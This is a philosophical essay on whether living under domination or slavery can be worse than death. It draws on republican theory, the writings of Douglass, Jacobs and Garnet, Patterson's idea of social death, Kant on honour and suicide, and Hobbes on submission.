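Pettit's reasons for valuing freedom suggest the opposite. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) says the usual view is that freedom from domination is valuable because it contributes to well-being, although some republicans influenced by Kant value it on other grounds. Pettit calls it a "gateway good" that makes other goods easier to obtain, and says it is not the only good in life. If so, a dominated person may still have some of the others, and the servant already has several that freedom was supposed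 to help her secure.

Another reason to doubt that domination alone makes a life worse than death is that domination is so common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) lists slavery, tyranny and the power of men over women in patriarchal societies as standard examples. If domination alone were enough, most people in history would have been better off dead, including nearly every woman whose husband had legal authority over her, which is very hard to believe. A republican could say that only the most complete domination, such as slavery, is so bad. But then being under a master's power is not enough by itself to make a life worse than death, and we need to explain why slavery does so when a tyrant's or a husband's rule does not.

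The slogan makes much better sense as a defence of fighting. Cicero told the Senate that it had a "great and almost certain hope" of liberty, and that fighting would be worthwhile even if the outcome were less sure. He had earlier offered to die "if the liberty of the city can be restored" by his death (*Philippics* 2.118). His aim was to free others, which does not require his own life under Antony to be worse than death.

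Caring about others can justify large risks. With the earlier values of 100 for a free future, 20 for a subjugated one and 0 for death, a rebel acting only for herself needed a chance of winning above 20%. Now suppose that victory would also free ten other people, and that defeat would kill only her. Submission gives the eleven people a total of 220, victory gives them 1,100, and defeat leaves the ten survivors with 200. If she counts everyone's good equally, she should fight whenever her chance of winning is above about 2.2%. She could therefore accept a 97% risk of death while believing that all eleven have lives worth living even under subjugation.

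A community may also have strategic reasons to say "liberty or death" and mean it. A conqueror who wants obedient subjects has less to gain from people who will fight to the end. The threat works only if people are prepared to carry it out, and believing that life after defeat would be worthless may help prepare them. The community therefore has a reason to teach its children this belief whether or not it is true. Once the war is lost, however, the threat has failed, and the survivors have to judge the lives they actually have.

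### Kolodny's objection

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with having a master. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a claim not to be set beneath others in a social hierarchy. As Wilson (2024) explains in a review of the book, Kolodny thinks this kind of subordination explains our unease about being under another's will better than the other person's capacity to interfere does.

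A gentle giant could overpower everyone in a community, but he has no wish to do so and goes to live on a nearby hill. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, explains that republicans generally think he still dominates the community, because he could come back at any time and nobody could stop him. Kolodny thinks its members are not his inferiors, because he does not use his power over them or think it right that he has it, and they do not bow to him. Even a kind slave owner, by contrast, keeps people as property, and they have to treat him as their superior. Kolodny can therefore explain what is wrong with a kind master by describing how master and slave actually live, without mentioning what the master might have done.

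Kolodny also argues that if unused power is enough for domination, nobody can escape it. The students in a classroom could drive out their professor if they all decided to, and any of us could fall victim to a large enough group of neighbours. If that possibility alone makes us unfree, the slave has no special complaint.

Pettit replies that Kolodny conflates two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *that* a group will form and attack me, but until it forms, no agent exists that could interfere with me at will. A master already exists, and it is possible *for* him to interfere whenever he likes, so his power is actual even if he never uses it. Groups can have this power too if their members know they can count on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the professor with a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. The diners have made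 no plan, but each can expect the others to help throw him out, so he is at their mercy in a way that the professor is not at the mercy of the students.

Other republicans, such as the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, concede more. Gädeke, whose work Icardi defends, counts power as domination only if it rests on the structure of a society. In her sense, a man who can attack a woman because sexist norms protect him dominates her, but a mugger who happens to catch someone alone does not dominate his victim. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, welcomes this account but says it is really about hierarchy. He takes it as further evidence that the idea of domination is an "unstable amalgam" of two worries, about being invaded and about being ranked below others.

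Pettit's reply seems right about the classroom, but it does less to show that unused power is a serious evil in itself. He says someone under a master has two reasons for concern. One is that the master might interfere, which matters more when interference is more likely. The other is being in the master's power, which remains a concern however unlikely he is to use it.

Much of the horror of having a master may come from the first concern. Suppose a kind master has a 2% chance each year of turning cruel, perhaps because he falls into debt or starts drinking. Over forty years, the chance that he turns cruel is about 55%. A young woman entering his service would have good reason to dread this, and if the cruelty would be terrible enough, her prospects might even be worse than death. If she reaches old age unharmed, she has been fortunate, because the danger never became a harm. The only things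 that then count against her life are that she spent it in his power and, perhaps, that she spent it as his inferior.

The people living below the gentle giant's hill have even less wrong with their lives. They run almost no risk and nobody regards them as inferior, so any grievance they have must be about his power alone. They might reasonably wish that he were weaker or lived further away, but it would be very odd for them to wish they were dead.

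## What enslaved and formerly enslaved writers said about death and bondage

Cicero, Seneca and Patrick Henry wrote about slavery as slave owners. In the nineteenth century, several Americans who had escaped from slavery also compared it with death, and they had experienced both whippings and kind masters. Harriet Jacobs, who escaped from North Carolina, wrote in the preface to *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861) that only experience could show anyone how deep and foul slavery was.

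Their books are imperfect evidence about well-being because they were written to persuade northern readers to end slavery, by people who had all become free by then. People who died in bondage left far fewer accounts of whether they had found their lives worth living. Some historians long doubted that Jacobs's book was true. *From American Antislavery Writings* (2013) describes how the scholar Jean Fagan Yellin settled the matter in 1987 with documents that identified many of the people in it and confirmed its main events.

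### Douglass's fight with Covey

Frederick Douglass was born into slavery in Maryland around 1817, escaped in 1838 and became a leader of the American movement against slavery. In 1834 his owner, Thomas Auld, hired him out for a year to Edward Covey, a farmer known for "breaking" slaves. Covey whipped him and made him work in all weather. In *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass* (1845), Douglass says he sometimes thought of ending his life during these months, but "a combination of hope and fear" prevented him. On Sundays he watched the ships on Chesapeake Bay and told himself that he might as well be killed running away as die where he stood. Then he reflected that his misery might make him happier once he was free.

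Frederick Douglass lived until 1895. If he had died in 1834, he would have lost about sixty years of life, all but four of them in freedom. He could not have known this, but even then he thought that what might come later was a reason to bear a life he hated.

That August Douglass collapsed in the heat, and Covey kicked and beat him as he lay on the ground. Douglass walked seven miles to ask Auld for protection, and Auld sent him back. In *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855), his second autobiography, Douglass says he then hid in the woods, where life "had almost become burdensome". He returned to the farm having decided to obey every order but to defend himself if Covey tried to beat him. On Monday morning Covey tried to tie him up in the stable, and they fought for two hours. Covey called for help from Bill, a hired man, and Caroline, a woman he owned, but both refused. Covey eventually gave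 up, and he did not touch Douglass in anger during the remaining six months.

Douglass's accounts of what the fight did for him differ slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frederick Douglass* (2012) prints the 1845 and 1855 versions together. In 1845 he says that however long he might remain a slave in form, he would never again be a slave in fact, and that any white man who wanted to whip him would have to kill him. In 1855 he says that he had become "not afraid to die", and that this made him "a freeman in fact, while I remained a slave in form". But he also tones the claim down, changing the "heaven of freedom" to "the heaven of comparative freedom" and calling a slave who cannot be flogged "more than half free".

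Epictetus also thought that losing the fear of death makes a person free, but he considered freedom entirely a state of mind. Douglass gained something outside his own mind, an end to the whippings, but only because Covey backed down. Maryland law allowed the authorities to hang a slave who resisted his master, and Douglass was surprised to get off so lightly. By the republican definition, he was as dominated after the fight as before it. Presumably he agreed that his freedom was incomplete, since he kept trying to escape.

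Douglass is saying that his readiness to die made slavery easier to live with, and he could enjoy that improvement only because he survived, so the famous sentence does not rank death above slavery. He also acknowledges that other people chose differently, writing that as long as slaves prefer "their lives, with flogging, to instant death", they will find men like Covey to oblige them. He means this as a reproach, but it implies that many people who had been flogged still wanted to live.

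In one line of the *Narrative*, Douglass goes further and says that the satisfaction of winning was full compensation for anything that might follow, "even death itself". If his future had held only more years like his time at Covey's, he might have lost little by dying. It is much harder to believe that one morning's victory could have made up for losing the life he went on to have. He left the line out when he retold the story in 1855.

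### Self-respect

In an influential interpretation of the fight, the philosopher Bernard Boxill thinks that Douglass recognised himself as a moral being by fighting back, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For Boxill, someone who recognises this has a duty to defend his self-respect and can expect other people to respect him. Douglass wrote that the fight "recalled to life my crushed self-respect". On this reading, Covey had harmed Douglass partly by making him see himself as someone who could be beaten at will, and fighting back undid that harm.

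This explains why the fight mattered so much to Douglass although it left him a slave, and why he would have been right to fight even if he had lost. But a man with an excellent future could have the same duty to resist, so the duty does not depend on how good or bad the rest of one's life will be. Olaudah Equiano, who bought his freedom in 1766, called slavery a perpetual state of war, a phrase that Harvard Magazine's *Vincent Brown writes war and empire into the history of slavery* (2020) discusses. If Equiano was right, a slave who fights his master is defending himself, and he needn't show that his life is worse than death to justify the risk.

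Self-respect may also be part of well-being, in which case losing it makes a life worse. Yet Douglass regained his while still enslaved, and others may never have lost theirs, or may have kept it in quieter ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia article points out that Douglass could not consistently require every enslaved person to have a fight like his, because he believed that all people have dignity by nature. Scholars also debate whether he makes resistance look too much like a test of manhood. His own story gives them some reason to, since Caroline could have overpowered Douglass but defied Covey instead. She took a greater risk than Bill did, because Covey owned her, and Covey struck her several times for it.

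### Hegel's bondsman

Paul Gilroy, a British sociologist, contrasts the fight with a passage by the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. In *The Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), Hegel imagines two self-conscious beings who each want the other to recognise them as free. They fight to the death to prove that they value this recognition more than their lives. But if one dies, the survivor gains nothing, since a dead opponent cannot recognise anyone. The fight produces a lasting result only when one gives in out of fear of death. The loser then becomes a bondsman who works for the winner, his lord.

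The lord's victory disappoints him, because the recognition he receives comes from someone he does not respect. The bondsman does better than he expected. He has feared death, and by shaping things through his work he gradually comes to see that he has a mind of his own.

Hegel's bondsman chooses bondage over death, and SuperSummary's guide to Gilroy's book *The Black Atlantic* (1993) describes Hegel as assuming that any modern person would do the same. Gilroy argues that Douglass's story of his fight reverses this, because the slave accepts the possibility of death rather than continue as he is, and the master gives in. Gilroy connects the fight with the case of Margaret Garner, who killed her daughter when slave catchers were about to take them back.

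Douglass differs from Hegel's bondsman in his willingness to risk death. He preferred a *chance* of death to further beatings, and he fought in a way that he hoped to survive. Because he was born a slave, he had also never surrendered to save his life, as the bondsman does. His fight could equally be read as Hegel's opening struggle, taking place sixteen years into his enslavement and ending in a draw, an outcome Hegel does not consider.

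Hegel may well have known that slaves would risk death. *Counter-violence, a 'Hegelian' myth* reports Susan Buck-Morss's thesis that he drew on the Haitian Revolution, in which the slaves of Saint-Domingue fought their masters to the death and won. If she is right, his bondsman, who submits rather than die, does not represent all slaves.

### "Hopeless bondage"

Douglass's clearest statement that death is better than slavery comes from his account of an escape he planned with several friends early in 1836. Auld had hired him out to another farmer, William Freeland, the year before. The group meant to take a canoe about seventy miles up Chesapeake Bay and then walk north.

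In the *Narrative*, Douglass says that he and his friends did more than Patrick Henry, since they could hope at most for "a doubtful liberty" and faced almost certain death if they failed. He adds, "For my part, I should prefer death to hopeless bondage." In *My Bondage and My Freedom*, he says he believes that every one of them would rather have been "shot down, than pass away life in hopeless bondage", though he also says that life is as precious to a slave as to his master. He explains that failure would have meant a lingering death in the rice swamps and sugar fields of the Deep South, where owners sold captured runaways, so the group was risking a worse form of slavery as well as death.

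Douglass is comparing two futures here, without mentioning disgrace. But he says "hopeless" both times. He writes that he hated being a creature of only the present and the past, and longed for "a future with hope in it". Hope can improve a slave's future in two ways. It comforts him while he waits, and if it is well founded, he may become free.

The chance of becoming free can make a large difference. Suppose a slave has forty years left, and that each year of slavery is worth −1 to him and each year of freedom 3, with death counting as 0. If he will never be free, his future is worth −40. If he escapes after five years, it is worth 100. Living is then better for him than death if his chance of escaping is above about 29%. He could think every year of bondage worse than nothing and still have good reason to go on living. Someone who would rather die than be enslaved for life may therefore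 still prefer to live if he has some hope of freedom.

It can be hard for an enslaved person to tell whether their bondage is hopeless. Someone betrayed the escape plan, and constables took Douglass and his friends to jail. After his friends were released and he was left alone, he sank into "the utmost despair" and thought he had lost any chance of freedom. By his own ranking, death would now have been better. About a week later, Auld unexpectedly sent him to Baltimore, where he learned a trade, and two years after that he escaped. Many enslaved people had far worse odds than Douglass, who was young, could read and lived near a free state, and the same despair might have been accurate for them.

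The friends' ranking was also less steady than the sentence about being shot suggests. The others had not seriously thought of running away until Douglass persuaded them, and one of them, Sandy, dropped out. Douglass admits that they sometimes came close to giving up, when "quiet bondage" seemed better than so much fear and doubt. Their friendship was also something good in their lives as slaves. In jail they cared little where they went as long as they went together, and they dreaded separation more than anything "this side of death".

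### A good master

Douglass called Freeland the best master he ever had until he became his own master. Freeland gave his workers enough to eat and time to eat it, let them rest at night, and did not strike Douglass once in 1835. Douglass loved the men he worked with. He secretly taught more than forty people to read at a Sunday school, and twenty years later he took more satisfaction in this than in any other work he had done.

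Yet Douglass was restless. He writes that a slave with a bad master wants a good one, but "give him a good master, and he wishes to become his own master". While Covey was beating him, he could think only about relief, but once he had food and rest, he began to think about freedom. He noticed the same thing later in Baltimore and concluded that a master who wants a contented slave must make him a thoughtless one. He thought the Christmas holidays served this purpose. Masters encouraged their slaves to get so drunk that the slaves were glad to go back to work and came away believing that freedom was no better than slavery.

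The year with Freeland is the closest Douglass's books come to subjugation without suffering. Even then, he describes his anguish on New Year's Day in 1836, when he reflected that he was still a slave for life. Freeland had also only hired him, so Auld could take him back or sell him. But Douglass's main complaint is that the powers of his body and soul belonged to another man who was in no way his superior, rather than that he might get a worse master. He was objecting to domination, which he had experienced both with and without beatings.

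Douglass's testimony is therefore good evidence that being owned can be bad for a person even when his master treats him well. It also suggests that a slave's contentment may be weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because it may last only until he has time to think. The servant who spent forty years happily with a harmless master might have felt differently if she had read what Douglass read.

Douglass's wish to be free grew stronger under Freeland, a good master, but he doesn't say that he wanted to die there. He says that he and his friends would gladly have stayed on the farm as free men.

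Douglass was readier to risk death after his life had improved, which may seem odd. If freedom is worth 100 and death 0, as before, kinder treatment that raises the value of a slave's future from 20 to 50 should make him attempt escape only if his chance of success is above 50%, rather than 20%. Douglass may have been less ready at Covey's because he had neither the strength nor the time to plan. Or rest and reading may have made freedom worth more to him, so that the gap between his life and a free one grew even as his life improved.

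### Jacobs in hiding

Harriet Jacobs writes in *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* that people treated her kindly until she came into the hands of the man she calls Dr. Flint, and that she had never wished for freedom before then. She was a child in those years, which may be why she had not wished for it. Flint pursued her sexually throughout her teens. When she ran away in 1835, her frightened relatives advised her to go back and ask his forgiveness. She refused because she had resolved not to turn back, and she writes that her motto was "Give me liberty, or give me death".

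Jacobs used Henry's words to mean that she would not surrender, whatever the danger. She then spent almost seven years in hiding, neither free nor dead, in a tiny attic above her grandmother's house where she could not stand upright. She could watch her children through a small hole, but they did not know she was there. She reached the North in 1842.

She says that she would have chosen the attic over her life as a slave, though white people considered that life easy and she had never been overworked or badly whipped. Her choice shows how much she was prepared to suffer to be out of Flint's reach. But Flint constantly harassed and threatened her, so she was escaping interference and fear as well as the power he held but had not used. She was also comparing two ways of staying alive rather than life with death.

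Elsewhere Jacobs compares slavery with death without calling slavery "hopeless". When her son was a baby, she sometimes wished he would die young because he was a slave. When he became dangerously ill, she writes, she prayed for his life more earnestly than she had ever prayed for his death. He recovered, and she calls it a mockery for a slave mother to pray for her dying child, since "Death is better than slavery."

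Jacobs means here that death would be better *for her son*, and this is the plainest claim about well-being in any of these books. But when she thought he was dying, she begged for him to live. Perhaps her love for him overcame her judgement, as she seems to have thought later, or perhaps his illness showed her that she had not really believed he would be better off dead. His future also turned out better than she feared, because his father bought both her children from Flint and they later lived in the North.

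### Garnet's address to the slaves

Henry Highland Garnet escaped slavery in Maryland with his family in 1824, as a child, and became a minister. In August 1843, at a national convention of Black Americans in Buffalo, New York, he gave a speech addressed to the people still in slavery. The original text is lost. According to the Colored Conventions Project's *Henry Highland Garnet's "Address to the Slaves" and Its Colored Conventions Origins*, we know the speech only from the convention's minutes, newspaper reports and the editions printed in 1848 and 1865.

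In the printed text, which the National Humanities Center reproduces, Garnet tells the slaves that it would be better for all of them to "die immediately, than live slaves" and pass their misery on to their descendants. Taken alone, this claim is stronger than Douglass's because it covers every slave in the country, including those with hope or a kind master.

In the surrounding sentences, Garnet proposes that the slaves tell their masters they want freedom and will accept nothing else, and then stop working. If the masters respond by killing them, he says, the masters will be responsible. He sees little hope of freedom without bloodshed, and he calls this plan the only hope of freedom within a generation. He is asking people to risk being killed for a goal they might reach, much as Cicero did when he called on the Senate to fight Antony.

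Garnet also appealed to duty. He argued that submitting to slavery was a sin, as Searchable Museum's *Henry Highland Garnet, Abolitionist* explains, and that slaves must use every means "that promises success". A sin is wrong even if it makes the sinner better off. By mentioning descendants, he also brought in other people's interests. A couple might find their own lives in slavery just worth living and still choose to die fighting rather than pass slavery on to their children and grandchildren.

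Part of his argument does concern the slaves' own well-being. In a passage that the Grateful American Foundation quotes, he says that they cannot be more oppressed than they have been or suffer greater cruelties. If so, they had nothing to lose by rebelling except lives that were already as bad as possible. That was not true of Douglass and his friends, who were well enough off at Freeland's to have a good deal to lose and expected recaptured runaways to be treated "ten times worse" than before.

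The convention rejected the address. Douglass, who then still hoped to end slavery by peaceful persuasion, was among those who spoke against it. Two years later he published his own preference for death over hopeless bondage, so he could agree with Garnet about how bad slavery was and still think a general uprising was a mistake.

### Social death

The sociologist Orlando Patterson made the best-known modern comparison between slavery and death. In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), he studied sixty-six slaveholding societies and defined slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". The masters' law and custom recognise none of a natally alienated person's claims of birth, including her ties to her parents, ancestors and children, so an owner may separate families at will. Patterson called this loss of recognised kinship, standing and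 honour social death.

Douglass's mother worked on a different farm, and he saw her only a few times, always at night. When she died, he felt much as he would have felt about a stranger's death. Slavery had taken the relationship from him so early that he could hardly grieve for it. On an objective list theory, the loss was grave even though he hardly grieved.

The "death" in "social death" is a metaphor. A socially dead person is alive, and their welfare may be high or low. Patterson's definition describes what masters and their laws refused to recognise, and we cannot work out from that alone how much good remained in a slave's life.

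The historian Vincent Brown argues in *Social Death and Political Life in the Study of Slavery* (2009) that Orlando Patterson drew on many societies to build an abstract model of slavery as social death, and that many later scholars mistook it for a description of how enslaved people lived. Brown begins with the death of a woman on the slave ship *Hudibras* in 1786. The other captives had loved her for her songs and speeches, and the women were mourning her on deck when the crew ordered them below. They protested so fiercely that the captain, fearing a revolt, let several of them return to watch the crew lower her body into the sea. Within weeks of losing their families, these women had formed a community that would take risks for one of its dead, even if masters might regard them as having no ties to anyone.

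Brown cites an early critic of Patterson, the historian Michael Craton, who asked how people without honour could have ranks and reputations among themselves, and how people without kin could have formed the families that historians have documented. Enslaved people also organised large revolts. Brown therefore calls social death a "receding horizon". The closer masters came to complete control, the more struggles they found over birth, sex, fellowship and death. He describes slavery as a predicament that people worked to escape or survive, and he thinks the threat of social death drove much of what they did. Patterson had partly anticipated him, writing that slaves cherished their family ties all the more because nobody recognised those ties.

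Brown's evidence shows that enslaved people had family, friendship, religion and shared political struggle, all of which almost any theory of well-being would count as goods. That makes it much harder to claim that slavery as such left nothing worth living for. Brown does not try to show that these goods outweighed the evils, and he does not deny how violent slavery was.

Some of the things that made life worth living also made enslaved people easier to hurt. Jacobs asks why a slave should ever love, when the people she loves may "at any moment be wrenched away". A mother who adored her children had more to live for than a woman with no ties, but her master could also use her children to threaten her.

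Belief in an afterlife also complicates the evidence. The women mourning on the *Hudibras* asked their dead friend to remember them to their friends "in the other country", where they expected to meet again. Douglass recalls that when he and his friends sang hymns about leaving soon for Canaan, they meant the North, while other slaves who sang the same words meant dying and going to heaven. The deprivation account sets the value of death at zero on the assumption that nothing follows it. Someone who expected death to take her home to her family could sincerely prefer it to slavery even if her life as a slave was, on the whole, worth living.

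## Kant's view that death can be better than dishonour

Douglass and Jacobs preferred death to slavery partly because of how bad they expected a slave's life to be. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) preferred death to dishonour, and he thought a person's happiness should not decide whether they live or die. He also held that suicide is always wrong. These views are compatible because Kant distinguished killing oneself from refusing to save one's life by doing something shameful.

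Kant published the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) and the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) himself. His *Lectures on Ethics*, where he discusses honour most, survive only in notes that students took and copied from one another, so their exact wording is less reliable.

### Misery and the duty to live

Ethics of Suicide's *Immanuel Kant* reprints a passage of the *Groundwork* about a man who is sick of life after a series of misfortunes. His principle is to shorten his life when living longer threatens more evil than satisfaction, which turns the deprivation account's test into a rule for action. Kant does not say that the man has misjudged his prospects. He told his students that if the question were how highly to prize life, "the rule of prudence would often indicate suicide as the best means". So he accepted that a future can hold more misery than happiness, but he denied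 that this gives anyone a right to end their life.

One of his arguments is that the man's principle could not be a law of nature. Kant says that self-love exists to keep us alive, and that a system of nature in which the same feeling destroyed life would contradict itself. Dowie (2022), in *Suicide and Homicide*, objects that this reasoning would also forbid firefighters to risk their lives. Kant could answer that firefighters do not act from self-love. But the argument is still weak, because a feeling could keep nearly everyone alive and lead a few people to their deaths without contradiction.

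Kant's better argument is that people, unlike things, are ends in themselves, and that nobody may treat any person, himself included, merely as a means. A man may have a diseased foot amputated to preserve himself. But if he ends his life to escape hardship, he destroys himself for the sake of comfort, and so treats himself merely as a means.

The philosopher Paul Edwards, whom Dowie discusses, thinks Kant confuses a duty to behave well for as long as we live with a duty to live as long as possible. Kant could reply that it is wrong to treat a person as something to throw away once keeping it does more harm than good. Yet someone who wants to spare a person unbearable suffering may be acting out of respect for that person. Dowie argues that Kant's own principles permit some suicides, such as when someone is about to lose their reason permanently. Few enslaved people could appeal to this exception,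 because slavery usually leaves a person's reason intact.

Kant's view implies that someone may have to go on living even when death would be better for him. In another passage of the *Groundwork*, included in Higher Philosophy's *Primary texts for Kantian ethics*, Kant describes a man in hopeless sorrow who wishes for death but "preserves his life without loving it", purely from duty. Kant thinks this man's decision has a moral worth that ordinary self-preservation lacks.

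### When to give up one's life

Kant did not think life valuable for its own sake. He told his students that a person need not live, but must live honourably for as long as he does. In Kant's view, a person should try to preserve his life only so far as he is "worthy to live". If he can survive only by violating a duty to himself, he must accept death.

Kant does not count accepting death rather than dishonour as suicide. Stellino (2020) explains in *Immanuel Kant. The Moral Duty of Self-Preservation* that Kant defines suicide by the intention to destroy oneself. A soldier who stays with his comrades and falls in battle is a "victim of fate". Likewise, someone who is killed for refusing to commit a crime intends only to refuse. Socrates took this kind of risk when he refused to arrest Leon of Salamis.

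Kant applied the distinction harshly to Lucretia, a Roman noblewoman who ended her life after a king's son raped her. He said she should have fought to the death instead. He added that a woman who can stay alive only by surrendering her person to another's will is obliged to give up her life. This seems badly wrong, because Kant treats what someone does to a woman as though she had done it herself. A woman who stops resisting because her attacker will otherwise kill her has not agreed to be his property, and the disgrace is entirely his.

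### Cato's apparent exception

Kant was more sympathetic to Cato, who ended his life rather than live under Caesar. In the lectures he sets out the case for Cato's decision. The Romans relied on Cato to resist Caesar, and if he submitted, they would ask what else they could do. His death might inspire them to fight on. Cato also believed that his life was over once he could no longer live it as himself. Kant admits that suicide appears justified in this case, and calls it the only example of its kind.

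Some scholars take this as a real exception to his ban on suicide. Stellino points out that they overlook a later passage in the same lecture, where Kant says it would have been noble of Cato to remain steadfast under any torture Caesar inflicted, but that killing himself was not noble.

Kant's advice can be adapted to Cato, though he had more reason to expect a pardon than torture. Cato could have refused to ask for mercy and left the decision to Caesar. If Caesar had spared him anyway, Cato would have conceded nothing, and by Kant's standards he could have lived on without disgrace. Plutarch's Cato would still have objected to owing Caesar his life.

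Kant also answers the Stoics, who thought that a person who can end his life at any time is free. He sees the attraction of the idea, since someone who is ready to die can tell a cruel tyrant the truth. But he thinks a person strong enough to overcome the fear of death has all the more reason not to kill himself.

In the same lecture, Kant compares human beings to bondsmen who have a kind master, God, and would deserve punishment if they defied his wishes. This is an odd comparison for a philosopher who thought everyone has a right to be his own master. However, his argument does not depend on it, since he says God forbids suicide because it is wrong, not the other way round.

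### Death or convict labour

Kant's best-known comparison between death and bondage is in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:333–334), where he discusses Lord Balmerino and other Scottish rebels who tried to restore the House of Stuart to the British throne in 1745. Kant supposes that some of them believed they were doing their duty while others were out for themselves, and he imagines a court that lets each man choose between death and convict labour. He is sure that the man of honour would choose death and the scoundrel would choose labour. He explains that the man of honour values honour even more than life, whereas the scoundrel would rather "live in shame" than die (Mary Gregor's translation, quoted in Pinzani's *Living Honestly and Killing Honorably*).

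Convict labour, as Kant understood it, could be very close to slavery. In *The Science of Right*, the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that the state may keep a criminal alive as "the mere instrument of the will of another". If the state gives him to a private citizen, he becomes that citizen's property. The owner may sell him and use him for anything except shameful purposes, but may not take his life or limbs.

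Kant uses the example to defend the death penalty, not to advise prisoners what to choose. He thinks the man of honour deserves less punishment than the scoundrel. Since the man of honour minds death less than labour, and the scoundrel minds it more, sentencing both to death would punish each in proportion to his guilt.

Kant's argument does not imply that a convict's life contains more evil than good. He does not mention how hard the work is, whether the prisoners have friends, or whether they can hope for release. Both men would lead the same life and differ only in what they value. A father might give up his life to save his child without thinking his life was bad, and the man of honour could give up his life for honour in the same way.

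Kant comes closest to a claim about well-being when he treats labour as a harsher punishment than death for the man of honour, since a harsher punishment is normally worse for the person. But he measures harshness by what each man most dreads, and people can dread a future that would be worth having. A little earlier, he wrote that there is "no similarity between life, however wretched it may be, and death", a line Ataner quotes in *Kant on Capital Punishment and Suicide*. Kant is arguing there that only execution can match the crime of murder. Since he thinks life and death are so unlike, he is not adding up the goods and evils of a convict's life and comparing the total with death.

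Ataner thinks Kant's support for execution conflicts with his ban on suicide. If reason cannot authorise its own destruction, then rational citizens cannot pass a law that might require their own deaths. If Ataner is right, a just court could not offer the man of honour the death he prefers.

Now suppose the court gives the rebels no choice and sends them all to labour. Kant forbids the man of honour to end his life, so he must serve his sentence and live as honourably as he can. He does the same work under the same guards as if he had chosen it. If those years were worse than death for him when he had a choice, they still are. But by Kant's standards he has done nothing shameful, because he never agreed to the labour.

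### Overpowered or servile

Kant sometimes suggests that subjugation is dishonourable even for someone who did not choose it. In the lectures he says that a person should sacrifice his life rather than dishonour his humanity "or allow it to be dishonoured". He also gives an earlier version of the rebels' choice, in which all the prisoners are falsely accused of treachery. He says the honourable ones would still choose death over the galleys, because they would not want to live among scoundrels as objects of contempt. Because they are innocent, their shame would have to come from how they lived or how other people saw them.

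Elsewhere Kant contradicts this. He told the same students that we can always go on living and doing our duty to ourselves, a claim that must cover people in chains. In *The Science of Right*, he states a duty of honour as "Do not make thyself a mere means for the use of others". Pinzani takes this partly as a ban on selling oneself into slavery. The duty concerns what a person makes of himself, and someone enslaved by force has not made himself a slave. Kant also holds that everyone is born with a right to be his own master, so anyone who enslaves another person violates that right.

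This second view is more plausible. If being overpowered were enough to dishonour someone, a tyrant could make anyone unworthy to live just by capturing them, and a person's worth would depend on luck in war.

The American philosopher Thomas Hill gives a clearer account of accepting an inferior standing. In *Servility and self-respect*, Hill (2012) asks why servility seems to be a moral fault even when servile people sacrifice only their own interests. His examples include a Black man who fawns on white people and a wife who submits to her husband in everything. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) describes the fault he had in mind as a failure to appreciate one's equal basic rights. Servile people either do not know that they are equal to others or care too little about it.

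On this account, being in someone's power does not make a person servile. Douglass was a slave when he worked for Freeland, but he knew that his master was in no way his superior. The freed slave in Epictetus who flatters rich men for his supper may be servile although nobody owns him. Whether the contented servant is servile depends on what she believes. If she knows that her master has no right to own her and stays because she legally has nowhere to go, she is overpowered but not servile. If she thinks that she was born to serve him, she is servile in Hill's sense. Even then, if her master brought her up to believe it, he deserves more of the blame than she does.

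Someone who agrees to submit in order to live is harder to judge. Suppose a conqueror will spare a captive who kneels and calls him lord. Kant's man of honour would presumably refuse. On Hill's account, the question is whether the captive undervalues his equal standing. He would if he knelt to get a better job. But he can kneel to save his life without believing what he says, and caring that much about his life does not show that he undervalues being an equal. Consent given under such a threat is also barely consent, as Rousseau saw in his example of the robber with a pistol.

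### Honour and a person's own good

Living on may still be good for someone even if it means losing their honour. Kant's own examples show that honour can be a poor guide to what is good for a person. Pinzani discusses two kinds of killing that Kant thought people committed for honour's sake: killing an opponent in a duel, and an unmarried mother's killing of her newborn child to escape disgrace. Kant doubted that the state could punish either with death while honour mattered so much in his society, though he called the laws of such a time barbarous. A sense of honour that makes a child's existence a disgrace reflects public opinion, which may have little to do with what makes anyone's life go well. A convict might lose his standing among Scottish lords and still find good friends among the other prisoners.

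Defenders of honour can reply that what matters is self-respect rather than reputation. According to Pinzani, Kant made a similar distinction between the love of honour, which is modest and rests on a person's own worth, and vainglory, which needs other people to think less of themselves.

Self-respect is plausibly part of a good life, and losing it can also spoil other parts of it. Imagine a rebel who betrays his friends so that the court will sentence him to labour instead of death. He may find it hard to enjoy anyone's company afterwards, because he thinks people would despise him if they knew what he had done. If his shame is deep and lasting enough, his future could be worse for him than death.

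But that future would be full of suffering, so it does not show that subjugation without suffering could be worse than death. Perhaps a lack of self-respect is bad for people even when they do not feel the lack, in which case Kant's scoundrel is badly off however cheerful he is. We would then have to weigh this harm against the pleasures and friendships he still has. And a prisoner who has betrayed nobody, and whom the court sends to labour without asking him, need not lose his self-respect. Any argument that death would be better for him has to rest on his loss of freedom or on the hardships that come with it.

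## The case for staying alive under subjugation

### Hobbes on submission

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) thought it reasonable to submit in order to live, whereas Kant took it for granted that only a scoundrel would choose convict labour over death. Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* (1651) in exile in Paris during the English Civil War. In the chapter *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, he considers a defeated man who, "to avoid the present stroke of death", agrees that the victor may use his life and body as he pleases. Hobbes says that people who are too weak to defend themselves may save their lives by flight or submission, whichever they think best, just as a small company of soldiers surprised by an army may throw down its weapons.

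Hobbes calls death the chief of natural evils. Gorham, in *Hobbes and evil*, finds this surprising, because Hobbes agreed with Epicurus that a person does not survive death. Gorham's explanation is that Hobbes valued life as the condition for pursuing anything else. For Hobbes, happiness is continual success in getting what we want, and power is our present means of getting some future good. Death takes away all of a person's power. A slave has very little, but he may still be able to please a friend, learn something or plan an escape.

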